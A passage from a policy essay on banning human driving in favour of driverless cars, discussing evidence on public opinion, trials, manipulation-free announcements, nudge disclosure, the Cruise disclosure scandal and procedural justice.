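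Party loyalty can affect support for a policy more than the passage of time. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* compared opinions before and after governments enacted welfare reforms. Support for cuts rose by 17 to 22 percentage points among voters of most governing parties, but by a similar amount among supporters of only one opposition party. When the reform expanded welfare, support rose slightly among government voters and mostly fell among opposition voters. If driverless cars became a party issue, a ban might win over only the mayor's supporters.

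Acceptance can also wear off. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* reports that satisfaction with New Zealand's Labour government jumped among both its own voters and those of the opposition National party when it announced a strict lockdown in March 2020. Labour voters stayed more satisfied for the five months of the study, but National voters returned to their earlier level after about 60 days. People may rally behind a government in a pandemic but not over traffic rules, so the rise is weak evidence about driving bans. The fall is more relevant because it shows that a survey in the first month can overstate support later in the year.

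### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

Stockholm's congestion charge is the usual example of a successful trial. From January to July 2006, drivers had to pay to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, then rose again when the charge stopped. In September the city's residents voted narrowly to keep the charge, and it returned permanently in August 2007. Streetsblog NYC, a news site that favours such charges, reported in *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing Same as It Ever Was* (2018) that about 40% of residents approved before the charge began and 70% a few years later.

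The trial had two useful features: a fixed end, so residents knew they would not have to fight to get rid of it, and a vote after they had seen the results. Edinburgh and Manchester held their votes before trying a charge. About three-quarters of voters rejected it in Edinburgh in 2005, and nearly four-fifths did in Manchester in 2008. Nobody knows whether people in those cities would have come to like the charge, and comparisons of support before and after a charge don't include them.

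Stockholm's figures can't show why opinion changed. Residents may have learned that the charge cut traffic, or they may have rationalized it once it became permanent. Their approval is some evidence that the rule is a good one only if it came from learning. The smokers in Ontario were rationalizing when they misremembered their own habits, and this taught them nothing about the smoking ban.

Pollsters tracked opinion on New York's toll, which was not a trial, both during a long period of uncertainty and after it took effect. The state authorised the toll in 2019 and expected it to begin in 2021. Lawsuits and federal reviews delayed it, and in June 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul paused it a few weeks before its new start date. *Congestion pricing* (Brachfeld, 2024) reports that voters were nearly twice as likely to support the pause as to oppose it, but tended to disapprove of her leadership in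 general. After the November election, she revived the plan with a lower toll, and most drivers have paid $9 a day to enter lower Manhattan since 5 January 2025.

Siena College polled voters statewide several times. The August 2024 figures below come from Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024), and the December figures come from Siena College's *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024). The March results are from NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls, city voters approve* (2025), and the May and June results are from Siena College (2025).

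| Poll | Status of the toll | Choice offered | For the toll | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Paused | Start it now or stop it for good | 22% | 59% |
| December 2024 | About to start | Support or oppose | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Two months old | Keep it or end it | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 | Four months old | Keep it or end it | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | Nearly six months old | Keep it or end it | 37% | 44% |

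Support was clearly higher after the toll began, but it did not rise steadily. Opinion also depended on where people lived. Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll Support for Congestion Pricing Keeps Rising* (2025) reports that voters in the city opposed the toll by 56% to 32% in December 2024 but favoured keeping it by 42% to 35% in March. Voters in the suburbs wanted to end it by 48% to 30% in March and by 58% to 29% in June. Suburban drivers pay the toll without getting quieter streets at home, which may explain why they still opposed it after it began. A ban on human driving in a city centre could divide residents from commuters in the same way.

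The pollsters changed the question between December and March, which may account for much of the apparent improvement. In December they asked whether people supported the plan. In March they told people that Hochul thought the toll was working and should remain, while President Trump considered it an unfair tax and wanted to eliminate it. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, published a separate poll about four weeks after the toll began that shows how much wording can matter. In that poll, 27% of voters in the state supported congestion pricing and 47% opposed it, almost the same as in December, yet 59% thought Trump should let it continue. Some people evidently disliked the toll but did not want the president to end it.

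Support for congestion charges tends to drop just before they start and recover afterwards, a pattern that Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) calls the "Valley of Political Death". Comparing later support with a poll taken during that drop will exaggerate the long-term gain. In a 2018 poll, 42% of New Yorkers supported the toll plan, the same as the share of city voters who wanted to keep the toll in March 2025. The polls used different questions and may have covered different voters, but they suggest that much of the rise was a recovery of earlier support.

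Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) describes the toll as a political success for Hochul by the end of 2025. It had at least survived the federal government's attempt to end it, which a judge blocked in May 2025. For a planner, a policy surviving its first year may matter more than winning a majority in the polls.

Even a popular congestion charge would be an imperfect guide to how people would react to a driving ban. Drivers can still drive if they pay the charge, and they notice within days that there is less traffic. A drop in crashes is much harder to notice. If a citywide ban saved 45 lives a year in the example city, hardly any resident would know someone it had saved, so most people would judge the ban by the price and waiting time of a driverless car.

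### A trial with sales workers

The best evidence on temporarily requiring people to use AI comes from a large online education company in China. Its sales workers booked trial lessons for children aged 4 to 15 and chose a teacher for each child. The company had built a matching algorithm that could choose the teacher instead, but workers used it for only about a fifth of prospective customers, often those who seemed least likely to buy. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, reports what happened when the company made some workers use the algorithm.

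The experiment ran from 30 May to 19 June 2019 with 171 workers. The company randomly assigned 59 of them to use the algorithm for every booking and 53 to book only by hand, and it let the other 59 choose. To use the algorithm, workers entered the customer's requirements and pressed a button, and it booked a teacher. Workers in the compulsory group did not see the usual list of teachers, so they could not easily get round the rule.

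After the three weeks, everyone could choose again. Over the next month, compulsory use raised voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points compared with the group that had been free to choose throughout. This was a large increase from a starting point of about 21%, but workers who had been through the compulsory period still made more than 60% of their bookings by hand. The effect did not shrink during the month, according to Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*.

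Changes in individual workers' use of the tool ranged from a fall of 42 percentage points to a rise of 85, according to Cao, Hu and colleagues' *Appendices for "How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption"*. Use rose more among workers whose sales had improved more during the compulsory period, and these workers also became more willing to use the tool for promising customers. The researchers therefore think that workers learned the tool was better than they had believed. Habit alone would not explain why the change depended on their sales.

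Some of this learning may have been mistaken. The share of bookings that led to a purchase rose by about 1.6 percentage points for the average worker in the compulsory group, but it rose by the same amount in the group that was free to choose, and the tool had no significant effect on sales. Workers who had to use the tool could easily have credited it with an improvement that the other group saw too. The tool did save effort, so workers had a good reason to use it more, even if some misjudged its effect on their results.

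Compulsion does not seem to have made workers leave. Thirty of the 171 workers left during the three weeks, but the share who stayed was almost the same in the compulsory group (81%) as among those free to choose (80%). Such high turnover suggests an unusual workplace, though, and the researchers measured workers' behavior more thoroughly than their feelings. Someone who resented the tool might still have used it to save time.

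Planners should be careful about applying this result elsewhere. The algorithm took over one small step of the job, at a company where managers could already tell workers what to do, and no one lost skills or income during the three weeks. The experiment also took place years before office workers had AI systems that could draft reports or handle customers, which threaten far more of their work. Xinyu Cao, who led the study, explained in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that the aim was to test the tool fairly. The company was not trying to change anyone's habits. Cao also warned that pressure without a clear explanation could increase resistance.

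The experiment supports temporary compulsion followed by a free choice, not permanent compulsion. If people keep using an AI system when they no longer have to, the planner may not need a mandate. If most of them stop, the planner should find out why before making the rule permanent.

### How a temporary rule can still be certain

A trial is temporary, so Laurin's theory implies that it should provoke reactance. Yet Stockholm's drivers and the Chinese sales workers seem to have become more favourable after temporary rules. The threat may have been small, since losing a freedom for seven months is less serious than losing it for good. The benefits people experienced may also have outweighed any reactance, because the charge cut traffic and the algorithm saved work. A trial of a bad substitute would not offer such benefits.

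It is plausible that people react less to an uncertain outcome if the procedure is certain, although no experiment seems to have tested this. Before Stockholm's trial, residents knew when the charge would start, when it would stop and how they could vote on it afterwards. Only the final decision was open. In the summer of 2024, New Yorkers did not know whether their toll would start or what it would cost. Opponents there could hope to stop the toll before anyone had tried it, while opponents in Stockholm had more reason to wait for the vote.

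People have a reason to campaign while a decision is still open. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, shortly before state regulators voted on expanding the service. The operator could also try to win the vote by cutting fares or adding cars for the trial year. The city could limit both problems by appointing an independent body to measure the results, and by requiring the operator to offer the same fares and number of cars as it would under a permanent rule.

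Unlike a trial period, a firm date lets people know when to stop relying on the old way of doing things, and it removes the hope that one more protest will stop the rule. But the rule has to actually be settled. A city that called a ban inevitable while a court was still considering it would be misleading people, and if it lost the case, they would have less reason to believe the next date it set.

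A responsible city would have to attach a condition to the date, because driverless cars might prove unsafe. For example, a law could begin a ban on 1 January 2031 unless an independent regulator found, six months earlier, that the cars caused more serious injuries per mile than human drivers. In Laurin's second experiment, even a small chance that the restriction would not take effect produced reactance, but that chance depended on a vote by officials, whom opponents could hope to persuade. A condition based on crash data gives opponents less to campaign for, though they could still try to change the test.

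### Choosing between a trial and a firm date

A trial is most useful when the planner does not know whether the AI system will work well locally. Suppose the planner for the example city thinks the AI's death rate might be 0.3 per 100 million miles, in which case a citywide ban would save 45 lives a year, or 1.5, in which case it would cause 15 more deaths a year. Over ten years, an immediate ban would save 450 lives or cause 150 more deaths. A one-year trial on a few streets, followed by a ban only if the results were good, would save about 405 lives in the good case and cause almost no additional deaths in the bad one. If the trial reliably showed which case was true, it would save more lives on average than an immediate ban whenever the planner was less than about 77% confident in the good case.

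That threshold depends on how quickly the city would correct a mistake. If it would repeal a harmful ban after two years, an immediate ban would lead to only 30 deaths in the bad case, and a trial would be better only if the planner was less than 40% confident. A city that can reverse its decisions quickly therefore needs a trial less. These figures don't account for public opinion, which could favour a trial even when the safety case is strong.

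The trial also has to measure something that happens often enough to show a difference. If 2% of the city's driving takes place in the centre, that is 100 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 1.2 deaths over that distance, and an AI with the lower death rate about 0.3. That difference is far too small to detect, and even a ten-year trial would compare only about 12 deaths with 3. Crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare. At the average rates the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found, human drivers would have about 406 crashes in the year and Waymo's cars about 128. The planner could therefore learn whether the cars crash less in this centre, but would have to infer the effect on deaths from evidence elsewhere.

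The trial should probably last at least a year, so that it includes every season. The planner should count crashes in nearby districts too, in case human drivers move there, and compare the results with a similar area that has no closure. Pollsters should ask the same question throughout, starting well before the launch, and should include commuters from outside the city. After the closure ends, the planner should measure how many people keep using driverless cars by choice.

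People can go back to driving after a trial only if the city keeps that option open. It should not remove parking spaces or let garages close during the year, and residents would need to keep their own cars. That makes the trial more expensive for residents than a permanent rule might be, since they would pay for both insurance and driverless rides. The city could give them ride credits to compensate. Similarly, an employer who tries out an AI system in place of a human counter should keep the counter staff employed until the decision, because otherwise the change will be permanent in practice.

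Some restrictions are impossible to test in this way. A planner would learn almost nothing from a one-year trial of a ban on selling new human-driven cars, because buyers could wait a year or shop in the next city. A firm date is also better when people have to make expensive or slow decisions, such as whether to replace a van or train as a taxi driver. They need to know the rule years ahead, and they lose money or time when the city is undecided. But the date should come only after there is good evidence of safety and the people affected have a substitute.

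Many cities could run a trial first and set a firm date later. The example city might close a few streets for all of 2028, publish the results by March 2029 and vote in June. If the vote went in favour, the city could set the permanent closure for January 2031. It should not announce that date before the vote, because residents would have good reason to distrust the next trial if the result of this one made no difference.

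## Explaining the restriction without manipulation

A city that wants to ban human driving has to tell residents what it plans and why. If people resist a rule less when they think it is settled, officials may be tempted to call a ban certain before the council has voted on it. That would be manipulative framing, which means presenting a restriction in a way meant to bypass people's judgement. Officials could also bypass people's judgement by making false claims or hiding options.

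### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats can do that too, so philosophers have tried to say what makes manipulation different. Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. A very heavy fine for driving on a closed street may be coercive, but it isn't manipulative if the city announces it openly.

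The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation is hidden influence, although nagging and guilt trips are obvious. Others think it is trickery that leads people to false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or bad reasons. Others emphasise pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a doctor making it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. Each account misses some clear cases, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover them all. Planners can instead check an announcement for hidden influence, trickery and pressure.

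An openly declared default is usually not manipulative. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018) describe the view that a design may be manipulative when people cannot easily see its purpose or how it affects their choices. On this view, a taxi app could preselect a driverless car without manipulating riders if it said why and showed the option of a human driver alongside.

An example in the encyclopedia counters one defense officials might give for a hidden default, that something has to be the default. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival is late for his interview.

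Four statements about a ban show where the line falls:

1. **"Sixty people died on this city's roads last year."** If this is true, it is ordinary persuasion, even if it upsets people. But it would mislead them in a campaign to close only the city centre, where about one of the 60 deaths would occur.
2. **"Driverless cars crash 76% less often than human drivers."** This was true of Waymo in Phoenix, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but the figure for San Francisco was 35%. An official in San Francisco who knew both figures and gave only the first would be tricking people. Every announcement leaves something out, so a useful test is whether the official would mind if residents learned what was missing.
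3. **"This is coming whatever you think."** If the council has yet to vote and could reject the ban, this gives people a false belief and presses them to give up. An official who sincerely expected the ban to pass could say so and give the date of the vote.
4. **"Exemptions may apply."** This is manipulative if the city has put the form where few people will find it. Every word may be true, but the city is relying on people not knowing about an option they have.

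### Gentle and commanding language

In March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a lockdown with the words "You must stay at home". Krpan and Dolan, in *You Must Stay at Home!*, tested whether commands like this backfire. In their largest study, 1,969 British adults looked at six Covid recommendations, such as washing their hands often, and each chose one they thought they could follow better. One group read nothing more. Another read that they absolutely must follow the recommendation for three days. The last group read that they were not obliged to follow it, and were asked whether they intended to.

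| | No message | Command | Gentle request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.85 | 4.51 | 2.91 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.45 | 3.51 | 2.34 |
| Intention to comply (0–10) | 5.16 | 5.74 | 6.38 |
| Reported compliance three days later (0–4) | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.04 |

The command made people angrier than the gentle request and produced weaker intentions, as reactance theory predicts. But people who read the command still had stronger intentions than people who read no message. The differences in later behaviour were not statistically significant once Krpan and Dolan corrected for the number of tests they ran. The gentle request also asked people to state an intention, which may have strengthened their intentions regardless of tone.

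A chatbot's tone can matter too. In *Polite But Boring?*, 158 people talked to a chatbot that advised them against something they planned to do, such as buying a large television. Average anger was 2.45 when the advice was blunt and 1.73 when it was polite. A third version pretended to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself. People found this about as threatening to their freedom as the blunt advice, so faking a slip is probably a poor way to soften a message.

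Reminding people that they can refuse is a popular technique for getting them to agree to a request. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants in total. Adding words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse" increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium effect. In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, however, the estimate was only 0.11, and the true effect could easily be zero. A city could use the phrase to promote a voluntary driverless service, but using it about a ban would be dishonest because people would not be free to refuse.

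Forbidding something may annoy people more than recommending the alternative. In one experiment, 71 people imagined a doctor telling them either that they should spend less than 45 hours a week on the internet or that they should not spend more than 45. The two instructions are practically equivalent, but average reactance was 3.63 for the first and 4.37 for the second, on a seven-point scale. Four more experiments on topics such as alcohol and red meat had similar results. But the samples were mostly small, and the participants only imagined receiving the advice.

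A planner might therefore write "Use a driverless car, a bus or the ring road" on a sign instead of "Do not drive here". But an announcement that listed only the permitted options could leave drivers unaware of the coming ban. The city should say plainly that driving will be illegal and then explain how people can travel.

### Stressing the public benefits

Granulo and his co-authors found that stressing a measure's benefits to society reduced reactance before the measure took effect. Lee, Cristello and colleagues had less success with a similar approach in *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions* (2021). They showed each of 1,850 adults in the UK and the US one of 36 messages in favour of raising the price of alcohol, tobacco or sugary products. Each message stressed one of four benefits: protecting children, preventing cancer, easing the strain on healthcare or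 reducing consumption.

The choice of benefit had no significant overall effect on reactance, and it affected only one of the three measures of support, support for ending discounts. Average support on that measure was 3.25 out of 5 for messages about children, 3.24 for messages about cancer and 3.04 for messages about reducing consumption. The product mattered much more, with support for ending discounts at 3.59 for tobacco and 2.85 for sugary products.

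These results suggest that a city shouldn't expect much from swapping one good reason for another. What people already think about driving probably matters more. But the results don't show that explaining benefits is useless, because every participant read about some benefit. Lee and colleagues also chose the four messages that did best in a pilot study, which would make differences between them harder to find.

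### Telling people about a nudge

A nudge, such as a default option, steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* sets out two opposing predictions about what happens when officials disclose a nudge. People might notice the attempt to influence them and resist it, or they might take the default as an open recommendation from someone who knows more than they do and follow it more often.

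Experiments mostly count against the first prediction. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. People were more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when researchers disclosed it, a medium-sized effect. Disclosure had no clear effect on people's perceptions, such as how much they felt the nudge threatened their freedom. In a separate University of Pennsylvania count of 87 tests, disclosure helped in 38% and made no difference in 60%, leaving about 2% in which it did harm.

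According to the American Marketing Association, researchers in one experiment offered people a drink without whipped cream by default and told some of them that the default was meant to encourage a healthier choice. Most people kept the default whether or not they knew its purpose, and most also kept it when the default was to have cream. The researchers found the same for financial decisions, privacy settings and saving energy.

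This is good news for honest officials, but the evidence is limited. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The benefit of disclosure also disappeared when they looked only at studies with a no-nudge group, though few studies had one. It is safer to conclude that disclosing a default usually does little harm than that it helps.

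Disclosure may also matter more when people have more to lose. Michaelsen (2019) concluded that nudges still work when disclosed, but that disclosure may have other undesirable results when the stakes are higher. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted to register people as organ donors by default, and many people responded by registering as non-donors. The stakes of taking away someone's car are closer to those of organ donation than to those of leaving the cream off her drink.

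The evidence on how people judge the author of a nudge is mixed. In *Does Revealing a Nudge Affect Trust?* (Johnson, von Helversen and Dawes, 2016), disclosure did not change people's trust in the politician who designed the policy. In a second study, people were less accepting of a default when they knew about it beforehand. In another set of experiments, with 1,915 participants in total, people who saw an open default and a hidden one side by side thought the open one was fairer. But people who faced a real choice, with nothing to compare it with, thought a default was less fair when the researchers disclosed it. This doesn't show that people prefer secrecy, since those who don't know about a nudge can't object to it.

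### When an AI system makes the case

A city could use chatbots to answer questions about a ban, or to argue for it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people would judge similar outreach by political campaigns. In February and March 2026, 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK named a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them, either to inform them or to change their minds, using either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

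This design separates dislike of persuasion from dislike of AI. The table shows how much each changed people's average answers on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |
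| Wish to avoid future contact | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant), −0.23 | +0.02, −0.03 (neither significant) |

People seem to have disliked persuasion and the use of AI for partly different reasons. Persuasion made people feel their freedom was threatened much more than AI did, which fits reactance theory. AI damaged the organisation's reputation at least as much as persuasion did, perhaps because people thought a machine was the wrong messenger for politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected each penalty to make the other worse, but found no sign of this. In the UK, using AI did less additional damage on some measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade people.

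A city that wants to keep people's trust should probably have human staff argue for the ban and use a chatbot, if at all, only for factual questions such as which streets will close. Even the chatbot that only gave information had a negative effect in this study. But the participants judged a description of a campaign that opposed their views, so they might mind less if a council's chatbot told them when the last bus leaves.

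### Pretending that a rule is settled

The case for falsely presenting a restriction as inevitable is stronger than it may sound. Suppose officials have good evidence that a citywide ban would save 45 lives a year, and that opponents are likely to delay it by a year. Laurin's experiments suggest that people come to accept a restriction if they believe it is certain. If officials falsely said the ban was certain, people might be less angry, fewer of them might campaign, and the ban might start on time, saving 45 lives. The lie would also spare people months of anger about something they would later accept.

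Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would probably approve. Someone who defends the false sentence can argue that 45 road deaths should count no less than the victims of a bomb.

The benefit of the pretence is uncertain, because the experiments on certainty were small and their participants could not check what they read. But residents can look up when the council will vote, and opponents have good reason to tell them. The pretence is most tempting when opposition is strong, which is also when someone is most likely to expose it.

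If the pretence were exposed, the city could end up worse off than if it had told the truth. Residents would learn that they could still stop the ban, which is what officials had tried to hide. They would also have a new and legitimate grievance, and a reason to doubt the city's crash figures even if those were accurate. Suppose a ban has a 60% chance of lasting if officials are honest, 70% if they pretend and nobody finds out, and 30% if somebody does. The pretence would then help only if the chance of discovery were below 25%, and the chance is surely higher than that for a claim about a public vote.

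Exposure plausibly does harm, but the 30% is a guess, and the experiments on disclosure cannot replace it with a measurement. In most of them, researchers told people about a nudge before or while they chose. In some, they told people afterwards and let them choose again, and the default still worked. But hearing about a default from the researcher who set it is very different from learning from a journalist that an official lied about a vote. A useful experiment would let participants discover that an official had falsely called a rule settled, and then measure whether they believed the official's next claim and obeyed the next rule.

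Pretending that a ban is settled also removes a check on officials' mistakes. A plumber who believes them may not bother to say that his tools won't fit in a driverless car. And if the cars are more dangerous than officials believe, opponents who gave up might otherwise have stopped a harmful rule. Unlike the interrogator in the ticking-bomb case, who knows that there is a bomb, officials have only an estimate of how many lives a ban would save.

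Some people would reject the pretence even if nobody ever discovered it and the ban saved lives, often because manipulation interferes with people's ability to make their own decisions. Residents are entitled to try to influence the vote, and officials would be secretly taking that chance from them. Any acceptance that followed would be poor evidence of legitimacy, since residents would be adjusting to a fact that officials had made up.

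Someone who cares only about consequences could accept all this and still favour a lie that was certain to work. This disagreement rarely matters in practice, because officials are almost never certain a lie will work and usually have an honest alternative. If people resist a restriction less once it is certain, the council can hold the vote, pass the law and then announce the date. The interrogator has no such alternative if the terrorist refuses to talk.

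### What Cruise did not tell regulators

The fate of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, shows what can happen when officials learn that they heard only part of a story. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

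The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed its cars. The department said that Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

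On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were tiny compared with the roughly $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. It never resumed its driverless service in California, and in December 2024 General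 Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the incomplete disclosure. California might have suspended the cars for the dragging alone, and General Motors said it left the business because of growing competition and the cost of expanding. Still, a human driver had caused the first collision, so a full account on the first day might have left Cruise in a much better position. Cruise's omission gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company told them. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the scandal did not end driverless taxis in San Francisco.

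Cruise misled regulators about a crash, which is different from misleading the public about a vote, but a city that banned human driving would depend on operators to report crashes fully. It could require them to hand over the complete recording and a written account of everything the car did, so that regulators don't have to spot the important part of a video during a meeting.

### Rewriting an announcement

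Suppose the example city has finished its trial in 2028 and published the results, and the council will vote in June 2029 on closing the centre to human drivers. An enthusiastic official might write:

> Human driving in the city centre is ending. Driverless cars are up to 95% safer, and 60 people died on our roads last year. This change is coming whatever anyone thinks, so you must prepare now. Exemptions may apply.

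The 95% comes from Waymo's comparison of serious crashes in other cities, and the 60 deaths are for the whole city. The announcement also hides the vote and doesn't say who can get an exemption. A better version would be:

> On 12 June 2029 the council will vote on whether to ban human driving in the city centre from 1 January 2031. You can send us your views until 1 May. If the ban passes, it will be illegal to drive your own car in the centre. You could still go there by driverless car or bus, or drive around it on the ring road. Driverless cars had 128 crashes in the centre during last year's trial. We estimate that human drivers would have had about 406 over the same distance. About one person a year dies on these streets, and the trial was too small to show whether a ban would change that. The first page of our website lists who could get an exemption. You can also phone us and speak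 to a person.

The second version is longer, and it gives opponents a date to organise around. It also admits that the city doesn't know whether the ban would save anyone in the centre, which may lose it some votes. But residents who check the figures will find them correct. If the council approves the ban, the city can replace the first paragraph with "The council has voted to ban human driving in the city centre from 1 January 2031", and people will have more reason to believe it.

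## Giving people a say, an exemption and a human alternative

The improved announcement asks residents for their views, mentions exemptions and offers them a person to phone. Keeping these promises takes time and money, and exemptions may let some dangerous driving continue. In return, the city might get a better rule and more willing obedience, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### What makes a rule seem legitimate

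Someone who loses an argument with the council may still accept the result if she thinks the council decided fairly. This idea is the basis of the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice, which MacQueen and Bradford (2015) summarise in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*. People look closely at how an authority treats them, and they think a process is fair when officials respect them, let them put their side and explain clearly what will happen. Fair treatment makes them more likely to accept the decision, see the authority as legitimate and obey the law later. Tyler's followers expect this willing obedience to last longer than obedience based on fear of punishment. Most studies find that fair procedure predicts perceived legitimacy better than an authority's effectiveness does, except perhaps in some developing countries.

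Even when officials are polite, residents facing a driving ban need to know who made the decision and how they can remove or overrule that person. If the council let an operator's software choose which streets to close, residents would have nobody to vote out. They will also notice who bears the losses. A ban that exempted councillors' official cars but not a cleaner's old hatchback would seem unfair even if the council explained it courteously.

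Most of the evidence for Tyler's claim is correlational. People who say the police treated them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate, but those who already trust the police may judge the same treatment more kindly. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher accepts that three decades of research have established the association, but he finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer would substantially increase public cooperation. To test whether fairer treatment increases legitimacy or cooperation, researchers have to change how officials behave and measure the effect.

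### Trials with drivers in Queensland and Scotland

The best-known trial took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 testing operations to run as usual or to follow a script (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012). An ordinary test took about 20 seconds and involved little more than instructions for the breathalyser (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). Officers using the script told drivers the stop was random, talked about deaths from drink-driving, invited questions and thanked them.

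Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also slightly more satisfied, by 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57% of them would have been more satisfied than the median driver at an ordinary test. Their self-reported compliance with the officer barely differed, by 0.07 standard deviations. Only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, calls the approach "Promising".

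MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the result during Scotland's Christmas road-safety campaign of 2013. They matched the country's 20 road-policing units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to use the new approach. Officers in those units carried a card listing key messages and gave drivers a leaflet explaining the campaign. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change.

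Drivers' opinions of how officers had treated them improved over the campaign in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the new messages. Satisfaction and perceived fairness so fell relative to the comparison areas, though both results were significant only at the 10% level. The messages had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on perceived legitimacy. Drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires, so the estimates are imprecise, but all seven were in the opposite direction to the one intended.

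MacQueen and Bradford could not say why. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport, and at least 80% of drivers gave positive answers on every question about the stop. The extra messages may have made conversations longer or more stilted. Poor communication within the police apparently also led to misunderstandings about what officers were supposed to do. In Queensland, by contrast, officers said almost nothing without the script. A planner might therefore expect a large improvement in manners to help a little, but a script for staff who are already friendly may do nothing or annoy people.

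Neither trial measured whether people later obeyed the law. Queensland's police measured this in a 2017 trial, in which they sent a letter with the fine to about half of some 16,000 drivers caught by speed cameras. The letter explained how officials set speed limits and what they spend the fines on. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 or over who received it were 11% less likely to get another speeding fine. The letter had no significant effect on younger drivers or on other offences. Since only one of the four tests was positive, some of that result may be due to chance. The letter also gave drivers no chance to reply, so the trial is better evidence about explaining a rule than about giving people a say.

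Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, conclude that fair treatment has social value in its own right but probably has only modest effects on legal compliance. That seems right. The main reasons for a city to consult residents are that they may know something officials don't and that they have a right to be heard about a rule that takes away their cars.

### Being legitimate and seeming legitimate

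Surveys measure whether people think a rule is legitimate, but its actual legitimacy depends on other things, including whether the authority had the legal power to make it, followed a fair procedure and had good reasons.

A legitimate rule can seem illegitimate when people misunderstand what it does. In November 2022 the elected county council in Oxfordshire, England, approved a trial of traffic filters in Oxford after a public consultation. Drivers of most private cars would be fined if cameras caught them passing certain points without a permit. A rumour spread that the council would confine residents to their own districts, and in early 2023 about 2,000 people joined a protest in the city. The rumour was false, because residents could still have driven anywhere by the ring road, and through the filters on up to 100 days a year. Opponents who feared longer journeys did have a reasonable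 case.

People can also mistake an illegitimate rule for a legitimate one. From 2015 the Australian government used software to estimate welfare recipients' debts by averaging their yearly income, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The government had largely removed the human checks that might have caught errors. Many people paid debts they didn't owe because they assumed the government must be right. In 2019, after pursuing more than 400,000 people, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. A survey of those who paid without complaint would not have reliably shown whether the scheme was lawful.

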